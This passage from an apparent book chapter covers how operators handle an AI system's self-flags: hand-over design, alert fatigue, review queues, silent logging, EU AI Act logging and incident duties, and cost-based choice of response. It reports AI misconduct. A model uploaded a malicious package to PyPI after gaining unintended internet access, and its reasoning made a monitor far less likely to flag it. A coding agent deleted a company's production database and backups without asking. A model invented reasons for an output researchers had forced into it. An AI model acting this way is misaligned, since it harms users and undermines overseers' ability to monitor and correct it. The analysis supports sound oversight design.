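A system that uses a language model can also easily make the opposite mistake of handing over too much explanation. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one, a configuration error gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, which it was not supposed to have. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as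 simulated.

Anthropic later tested whether an AI monitor would have caught the behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it saw only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, but about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning. The reasoning had led it to classify the activity as permitted.

This result came from an external monitor, so it doesn't tell us how a person would have reacted. But people in the photograph experiment were also swayed by a wrong answer, and a fluent argument could make a wrong answer harder to resist. The model interpreted the evidence differently when it couldn't see its own account of events. Anthropic showed the result of each tool call separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly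 drew this conclusion.

Leaving the reasoning out altogether would be a mistake. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written about the harm, perhaps because the harm was hard to see from the rest of the record. Instead, the person should first see the original request and the raw results, and make a provisional judgement, before reading the model's answer and its reasons. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a similar, earlier design by Ma and colleagues. When that system predicts that the person is more likely to be right than the AI, it either withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has decided independently.

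This order needs some adjustment for agents, because nobody can approve an action without knowing what it is. The hand-over should describe the proposed action and its effects first, and give the argument for it later. It should also say what the agent has already done and whether anyone can undo it. Otherwise the person may think they are preventing something that has already happened.

In an example from Anthropic's post on agents, Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. A message that says only "Submission failed. Continue?" would leave the user in much the same position as the operator at Tyler. A useful message would say that the hotel charge is over the limit, that Claude doesn't know the limit, and that the other receipts have gone through. It would include the receipt and the system's original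 error message, ask whether Claude may look up the expense policy on the shared drive, and say that the charge will stay unsubmitted until the user replies.

An operator can test a hand-over before relying on it by using past flagged cases with known answers. Some reviewers get the case alone and others get the full hand-over, and the operator compares their errors. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections should be counted separately, because the clinicians made different kinds of mistakes even though their overall diagnostic accuracy barely changed.

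## Too many flags for the people who review them

A well-designed hand-over helps only if someone reads it. The assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day flags 875 of them. At four minutes each, reviewing the flagged answers would take more than 58 hours of work a day. Cases will pile up if the operator hires too few reviewers, and reviewers who see too many cases may stop paying attention.

### Fatigue and backlogs

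*Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's attention to warnings as the warnings multiply or repeat. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two explanations. One is *overload*, where people receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss important warnings among the useless ones. The other is *desensitization*, where people respond less to a warning the longer they are exposed to it.

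The explanations suggest different remedies. An operator can relieve overload by removing useless warnings or simplifying the work. Retiring old warnings or changing how they look would make more sense for desensitization.

A backlog is a separate problem. It grows when cases arrive faster than the staff can decide them, even if every reviewer is fully alert, and more careful reviewing can make the wait longer.

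### Reminders in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. Between 2010 and 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. A typical clinician accepted 19% of their reminders.

Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% would accept 14%. The rate was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. It did not vary with how many patients or visits a clinician had. These results fit overload from the number of reminders in a visit rather than from how busy the clinician was.

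If extra reminders caused the drop, going from three reminders per visit to four would lower the acceptance rate by 30%, so clinicians would accept about 7% fewer reminders in total despite receiving 33% more. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit.

But the researchers only observed the clinicians and didn't vary the number of reminders. The analysis adjusted for the fact that patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, but a doctor with a very ill patient may still sensibly postpone a routine test. A clinician who rejected a reminder for a good reason in March will probably reject it again in June, so repeated rejections aren't necessarily a sign of fatigue. Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which a simple theory of overload wouldn't predict.

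The study found no sign of desensitization among the 46 clinicians in that part of the analysis, whose acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, though. An earlier study cited in the paper found that clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

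### Why a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue

People often cite the share of warnings that clinicians override as evidence of fatigue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Across the studies, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts, and expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

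| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The ranges are wide, probably partly because the hospitals' software and the reviewers' criteria differed. Still, many overrides were correct. More than half of the assistant's flags are false, and even a fully attentive person should overrule those.

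A more useful test is whether people treat good and bad warnings differently. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. The researchers conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely, which would mean that most of the overrides were sensible.

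However, clinicians also overrode 98.8% of the alerts where the hospital had no record that the patient had received the drug, and 98.5% of those that warned of a potentially life-threatening reaction. Attentive clinicians would presumably have overridden fewer of these. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and select a meaningless reason for overriding it. It seems that the hospital had a great many false alerts and that its clinicians also habitually dismissed alerts without reading them.

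### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code normally asked users to approve individual commands until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace most of these prompts by default with a classifier, a separate model that blocks risky commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Like an override rate, this figure proves little about attention by itself, because most commands are safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is less likely with a single command. In software, researchers can test attention directly by planting a known danger.

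The company's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

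Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the poor results, because testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Preventing the decline entirely would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Some testers may not have understood the commands. Others may have been in the habit of clicking through prompts before the session began. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2010 research by Böhme and Köpsell showing that people tend to accept consent dialogs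 that resemble familiar boilerplate.

These results don't transfer directly to self-flags. Rules triggered the prompts whether or not the model had any doubt, so nearly all the prompts concerned safe commands. Someone reviewing the assistant's flags would find a fault in almost half of them, so they would have more reason to keep reading. The experiment is a better guide to flags for very rare faults, where precision might be 1%.

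The testers also risked little, because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own code. Developers may protect their own projects more carefully, although they may also be in more of a hurry. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison and used it to justify the new default.

The planted commands were probably easier to recognise than many real dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action.

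Too many prompts can also lead people to switch off review. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

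Operators should be careful about treating approvals as a sign of trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. If an operator stops asking about an action once users have approved it often enough, it could be mistaking the users' tiredness for consent.

### How quickly a queue grows

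Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 15 cases an hour, and *a* cases arrive in an average hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, cases arrive at random and independently of one another, some take much longer than others, and the average time from arrival to decision is

1/(15 − *a*) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
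|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 2 |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour | 14 |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours | 29 |

At 15 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. Going from 12 to 14 arrivals an hour adds 17% more work but triples the delay, because the reviewer's spare capacity falls from three cases an hour to one. The reviewer needs that capacity to clear the backlog after a busy spell. Sending more cases to a reviewer who is idle for a fifth of the day would therefore make everyone wait much longer.

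A short surge can create a backlog that lasts for hours. If 40 cases arrive in one hour, a reviewer who can handle 15 an hour falls 25 behind. Even if arrivals then return to 12 an hour, clearing the backlog takes more than eight hours.

Reviewers decide cases sooner when they share a queue. If two reviewers each receive 14 cases an hour separately, the average case waits an hour for a decision. If both draw from a single queue of 28 cases an hour, the average wait is 31 minutes. The assistant raises about 36 flags an hour around the clock. Two reviewers would fall behind at that rate, so the operator needs at least three on duty at all times.

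### The San Francisco blackout

The formula is too optimistic when many flags have the same cause, because they arrive together. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. These requests are self-flags because the car's own software sends them.

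Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One worker for about every 43 cars can be enough only if few cars need help at the same time. Outsiders can't work out the normal load from these numbers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote workers intervene.

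Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline of the blackout. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and the cars handled them without notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

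Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's delayed cars also held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so the surge had also created a queue for the people trying to deal with the delays.

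Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. A rate of requests that had suited a small fleet was too high for a large one in a citywide outage. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have problems.

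Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out for the whole fleet. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's product director, cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote workers at dark lights.

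One decision about the region can therefore replace many nearly identical questions. It also removes a check, and an error in that decision would affect every car there. We can't tell from the shorter queue whether the cars are as safe at dark lights as they were when a person confirmed.

Reviewers may also need to handle related flags together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. Workers might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

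### Sending fewer flags

Extra flags can make reviewers less attentive, so a system that escalates more cases may catch fewer faults. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two coding agents, one that asks for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The person supervising the second may approve a malicious action out of habit, whereas the person supervising the first would have read the request.

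A small loss of attention can cancel the benefit of extra flags, as figures from Allahyar and colleagues show. Raising their threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the number of flags from 32 to 44 per 100 answers and recall from 82% to 92%. If a reviewer catches every flagged fault at the lower threshold but less than 89% of them at the higher one, more faults would go uncaught than before.

A second automatic check can remove many false flags, but it usually removes some real ones too. Anthropic's command classifier uses a fast filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The slower check reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

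Operators should first try to reduce flags in ways that lose less information, such as merging repeated flags about the same fault or asking one question about a shared cause. They can also limit the damage an action could do, so that fewer actions need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has configured it correctly.

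### Severity tiers and daily limits

Sorting flags by severity lets people deal with the worst ones first. The label alone may achieve little, since the Alabama clinicians overrode warnings of life-threatening reactions almost as often as other warnings, so the severity of a flag should also determine what the system does with the output. A severe flag could hold the output until someone decides what to do with it, while a minor one goes into a list that a reviewer checks later.

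Reviewing urgent cases first makes a large difference in a busy queue. Suppose two of the 14 cases arriving each hour are urgent, and the reviewer takes them next after finishing the current case. Under the same assumptions as before, urgent cases take about eight minutes on average and the others about 69, compared with an hour for everyone in a single line. The other cases are delayed only slightly because so few are urgent. If most flags were labeled urgent, the advantage would largely disappear.

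Some cases need a separate queue. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that driverless-car companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. A company is unlikely to meet that deadline if those calls and routine requests compete for the same staff.

A fixed daily limit protects reviewers' attention more directly. One reviewer handling 12 cases an hour for eight hours can take 96 a day, so the assistant's other 779 flags need a different response. If the system chose the 96 at random, they would contain about 44 of the 400 flagged faults. Choosing the cases with the highest expected harm (the chance of a fault multiplied by the damage it would do) should work better. To find a sensible limit, the operator can plant known faults among the cases and count how many cases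 the reviewer handles before starting to miss more of the planted faults.

A fixed limit can hide a sudden rise in faults. If an update breaks the assistant and it flags thousands of real faults, the reviewer still sees only 96. The system should therefore count the flags above the limit and alert someone if their number rises sharply, as Waymo now does with requests about dark lights. An attacker could also use up the limit.

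### When nobody answers

Any limit or backlog leaves some cases without a decision, so the system needs a default for them. Automatically releasing outputs after a time limit is a poor choice for serious faults, because outputs would get the least review during a surge, when faults may be most common. Anthropic set a stricter rule for Claude Code's auto mode. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the process.

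Stopping is usually safe for a coding agent, since an unfinished program rarely hurts anyone. Waymo's cars also stopped and waited. One car doing this on a quiet street does little harm, but during the blackout the same default blocked intersections and emergency vehicles. A car that gets no reply should pull over out of the way where possible. Waymo gave its fleet that instruction only after the queue had formed. Operators should test a default with many cases waiting at once, because that is when the system will use it most.

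It may be better to pause the service before the flags arrive. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo announced a pause in rides ahead of a forecast storm. Passengers lose their rides, but no car has to wait in an intersection for a reviewer to respond.

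## Recording the flag silently, and telling users later

A reviewer who handles 96 cases a day leaves 779 of the assistant's 875 daily flags without a decision. The easiest way to handle the rest is to log them silently. The user gets the same answer as if there were no flag, so logging is worthwhile only if someone later uses the record.

### How a log differs from an ignored flag

A log of flags is useful only if a named person reviews it at set times and must act when the flags reach an agreed number, such as 30 on one subject in a day.

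The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after automated messages about a fault went unread, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that routed its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

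When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old code on 212 customer orders. That code used to stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

The e-mails concerned a different set of orders, and their error message didn't indicate that the server would flood the market. The SEC calls them only a "potential opportunity" to find the fault. But the message named a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and it appeared on the morning the new code was due to go into use. Knight should have acted on it the first time it appeared, because even a single instance of an error that should never occur justifies an investigation.

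Human monitoring without an enforced limit wasn't enough either. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account as trading began, but their monitoring screen didn't display the account's $2 million limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account passed it. Knight also had no procedure for responding to serious incidents, and staff didn't use the e-mails to diagnose the problem even after the losses had started.

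Ordinary software wrote the e-mails, so they weren't self-flags in the sense used here. But an operator that sends a model's flags to a shared mailbox sets up the same arrangement.

### What silent logging is good for

The best use of silent logging is to test a flag before relying on it. An operator who trusts a benchmark's precision figure and starts withholding flagged answers on the first day may be withholding mostly good ones. If the operator logs the flags for a week instead, the assistant will produce about 6,100 flags, and checking a random 200 would be enough to estimate a precision of 46% to within about seven percentage points.

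The log should store the confidence score as well as whether it crossed the threshold, so that the operator can use the same reviewed answers to work out how other thresholds would have performed. An operator who releases the answers instead of withholding them can also see what happened next, such as whether the customer complained or the code passed its tests.

A log can also reveal clusters of faults, even when most individual flags are false. Suppose the assistant gives 200 answers about refunds each day. At its usual rate, the model would flag 17 or 18 of them, give or take about four. If it flags 45 on the day after the company changes its refund policy, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

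Some faults are visible only when someone compares related answers. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution with 27 questions, each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The answers averaged 23.15 points out of 24. But for five of the 27 questions, the best and worst answers across the three languages differed by at least three points, and in one case by nine.

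An automatic judge gave the scores, so they weren't self-flags, but the log is a good model for recording self-flags. An answer becomes a candidate for review if it scores below 20, if its group differs by three points or more, if the judge gives it any risk label other than "excellent", or if a person marks it as a failure. Each confirmed failure has its own record with the question, the language, the batch, the review result and whether the fault returned after a repair. Meng presents the study as a pilot and doesn't claim the method has reduced risk.

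The remaining use is reconstructing an incident, for which the operator needs to know which model and prompt produced the answer, what evidence the model had, and who received the output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. At Knight, a complete archive of the e-mails would have shown that the system sent them, but not who thought it was their job to read them. The log should therefore also record who opened the flag, when, and what they decided.

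### Checking the answers nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged answers measures the flag's precision but not its recall. An operator who finds 400 faults among 875 flagged answers can't tell whether the model missed 10 others or 4,000. The operator can estimate that number only by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged answers.

This takes much more work because faults are rare among unflagged answers. In the example, 100 of the 9,125 unflagged answers are faulty, and the true recall is 80%. The table shows what the operator could conclude from samples of different sizes, assuming that it already knows about the 400 flagged faults and finds about the expected number of unflagged faults in each sample.

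| Unflagged answers reviewed | Faults found | Plausible range for recall (95% confidence) | Reviewing time at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 55–97% | 13 hours |
| 500 | 5 | 65–93% | 33 hours |
| 2,000 | 22 | 73–86% | 133 hours |

With a sample of 200, there is also an 11% chance of finding no faults, and a careless operator might then report that the flag catches everything. The larger sample is manageable if the operator spreads it over a month, at about 67 answers a day, and nobody changes the model or the prompt during that time.

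Reviewers will find more faults per hour if they concentrate on answers that only just escaped a flag, but the operator then has to weight the results. If reviewers check one in four of the borderline answers and one in 32 of the rest, each fault they find counts as four in the first group and 32 in the second. Reviewers still need to check some of the confident answers, because self-flags are worst at catching faults that the model doesn't recognise.

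Reviewers shouldn't know which answers the model flagged, since they might look harder at those and approve the others with little checking. They will also miss some faults, particularly ones with no visible sign, and every fault they miss in the unflagged sample makes recall look better than it is. Using another model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. In Meng's pilot, the automatic judge labelled some of its own low-scoring answers "excellent".

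### Whether silence wrongs the user

The main objection to silent logging is moral. The operator has a reason to doubt an answer the user is relying on, and anyone in that position should normally say so. A pharmacist who suspected a misprinted dose, for example, would tell the patient rather than just make a private note.

How convincing this is depends on how likely a flagged output is to be faulty. When 5% of the assistant's answers are faulty, a flag raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 46%, which most people would want to know. But in the example where only 0.063% of outputs are faulty, a flagged output has about a 1% chance of being faulty, slightly less than an unflagged answer from the assistant. A duty to warn users depends on the chance of a fault and the harm it would do, so if the assistant has no such duty for its unflagged answers, a flag alone can't create one in the second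 example.

The operator also doesn't know how much doubt a flag should raise until it has measured the flag's precision. This justifies a short silent trial, during which users get the same answers as they would without the flag. But it doesn't justify running the trial indefinitely, or including medicine doses or irreversible payments, where even a modest chance of a fault may be worth a warning.

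A stronger version of the objection is that the user should decide what level of doubt matters. One person may ask about a court deadline out of curiosity while another person's lawsuit depends on the answer, and the operator usually can't tell them apart. One reasonable compromise is to let users choose to see the flags, along with how often such flags are right.

Once a reviewer confirms that an answer is faulty, the operator can no longer cite uncertainty as a reason not to tell the user. If a reviewer checks 96 randomly chosen flagged answers a day, about 44 will be faulty, and the operator should tell the people who received them. That requires a way to contact them, so an operator that can't connect a log entry to a user shouldn't release seriously doubtful answers on the assumption that it can correct them later.

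### Warning labels

The photograph experiment by Bondi and colleagues suggests that labels have limited benefit, even though they seem to avoid the drawbacks of silence and withholding by giving the user both the answer and a warning that it may be faulty.

Showing people the classifier's doubtful answers made them worse at judging photographs. Telling them that the classifier had deferred roughly cancelled this harm, but they did best when they saw only the notice, without the answer. These people could judge the photographs for themselves, but a chatbot user often has no independent way to judge a reply, so the label has to point them to a source where they can check it.

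Wording matters too, since readers can mistake a deferral for a "no", as the clinicians may have done. Unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, a label such as "This filing deadline may be out of date; check the court's website" identifies the doubtful part and tells the reader how to check it.

False flags are a problem for labels too. At a precision of 14%, six in seven labels would be on sound answers, and users would have good reason to start ignoring them. Users who take every label seriously can lose as much time as if the system had withheld the answer, because looking up the whole answer from scratch takes the same six minutes either way. Labelling is better than withholding when checking an answer is quicker than finding one, or when the user can safely skip the check.

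### When the flag arrives after the harm

Sometimes a model flags its output only after the damage is done, when a label can no longer help. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting company Railway. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

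The Tom's Hardware article *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes parts of the agent's written account. The agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and hadn't read Railway's documentation. It also wrote that it had decided on its own to delete the data to fix a credential mismatch, when it should have asked first.

The agent's central admission was true: PocketOS had lost its data, which could be confirmed without the agent's account. An investigator could also check the agent's claims about what it had read and whether it had asked against the record of its actions. Its account of its reasons is much harder to verify. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to be wary of the details because some came from the chatbot.

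That caution is justified because a model's fluent explanation of its motive can be false. Brinsa's *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers forced the word "bread" into a Claude model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model usually said the word was an accident and apologised. The researchers then planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity and asked again. This time, the model accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are false, because the researchers had tampered with the model.

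The quoted confession is also about the agent's conduct, which was only part of the cause. According to The Verge, the agent had found an access token that PocketOS hadn't realised could delete the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. An operator who corrected only what the agent confessed to might tell it to ask next time but leave it with access to the same token.

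The confession couldn't restore the data either. The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got it back, and according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore it within an hour of getting involved. Recovery depended on the hosting company's help, which an operator shouldn't count on. Operators should keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't delete.

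After a late flag, the operator should first stop the agent and save the current state, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence. It can then roll back the change and look for places where the faulty output was copied. If an agent writes the wrong delivery date in a customer's record, and other software puts that date in an invoice and an e-mail, restoring the record won't correct the invoice or the e-mail. The operator can find them only if it has logged where each output went.

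The error may affect people who never used the system, such as the customer waiting for the delivery. The notice should identify the wrong information, correct it and list anything the person now needs to do. The operator will usually want to confirm a late flag before sending a notice, to avoid alarming people over nothing. But if confirmation would take until tomorrow and a patient is due to take the doubtful dose tonight, the operator has to send the warning first.

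### Logs and incident reports under EU law

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically, including events relevant to identifying risks. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs or scores credit applicants as examples of high-risk systems. The article doesn't mention models flagging their own output, but a flag on a faulty credit decision could well be relevant to identifying risks.

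Providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor how the systems operate. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

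These duties aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Recording events, keeping logs, monitoring and suspending use | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems | Disputed: 2 August 2026, or the dates above |
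| Reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

Sources disagree about when Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* give August 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The literal text favours August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that this is the Act's general starting date and that the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, which doesn't include Article 73.

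But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk *are* in the postponed part. The European Union also amended a transitional clause so that, outside the public sector, the Act generally covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market by the later dates only if the systems' design changes significantly after that. Under that wording, the provider of a system launched today might not have to report anything under Article 73. A provider that doesn't want to argue this in court should prepare to report now.

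Once the duty applies, a provider must report within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists a rule relevant to rollback, under which the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

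Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code of Practice for these companies, which OpenAI has signed, goes further than the Act because it also takes account of near misses (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A flag that stopped a dangerous action in time could be evidence of a near miss, but only if someone has kept and read it.

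None of these articles requires an operator to tell a user that the model flagged an answer. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system is used to help make a decision about them. A rejected loan applicant could therefore learn that a model was used in the decision but not that it had flagged its own output as faulty.

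## Choosing a response by its expected cost

Chow's rule compares releasing an answer with withholding it. An operator can extend the same calculation to human review and retrying, and so compare all four responses to a flagged output.

### The four-way comparison

The assistant flags 875 answers a day, of which 400 are faulty, so the chance *p* that a flagged answer is faulty is 46%. As before, a user who gets no answer loses 6 minutes. A released fault wastes *L* minutes, and a review takes 4 minutes of someone's time. The table gives the expected cost of each response in minutes, assuming that reviewers catch and correct 90% of the faults and never spoil a sound answer. Logging takes almost no time, so it has the same expected cost as a plain release.

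| Response | Expected cost | *L* = 5 | *L* = 30 | *L* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release and log | *pL* | 2.3 | 13.7 | 183 |
| Review | 4 + 0.1*pL* | 4.2 | 5.4 | 22 |
| Withhold | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Releasing loses the least time on average when a fault wastes 5 minutes, review when it wastes 30, and withholding when it wastes 400. Review is better than releasing when 4 + 0.1*pL* is less than *pL*, so when *L* is above 4/(0.9*p*), or about 9.7 minutes. Withholding is better than review when 4 + 0.1*pL* is more than 6, so when *L* is above 2/(0.1*p*), or about 44 minutes.

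For the most harmful faults, withholding the answer is better than sending it to a human reviewer, but only if the user has another source. Reviewers miss a tenth of the faults, so almost 5% of the answers they send out are still wrong. Each wrong answer wastes 400 minutes, which makes an average loss of 18 minutes per case. Looking the answer up elsewhere takes the user six minutes.

Review never has the lowest expected cost if it takes more than 5.4 minutes (90% of the cost of giving no answer), whatever the stakes or the flag's precision. Its value also depends heavily on how many faults the reviewers catch. With *L* at 30, withholding the answer is better unless they catch more than 85%. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so an operator should measure its own reviewers' catch rate before relying on review.

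### When to try again first

A retry is worthwhile if it lowers the expected cost of the system's next action by more than the cost of the retry itself. If a retry takes eight seconds, it adds about 0.13 minutes of waiting for the user. The next table shows the expected cost of the best policy with and without one retry, excluding that wait. It covers both earlier cases, one where errors are accidents and one where the model always gets the same questions wrong.

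| Cost of a released fault | No retry | Retry first, accidental errors | Retry first, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

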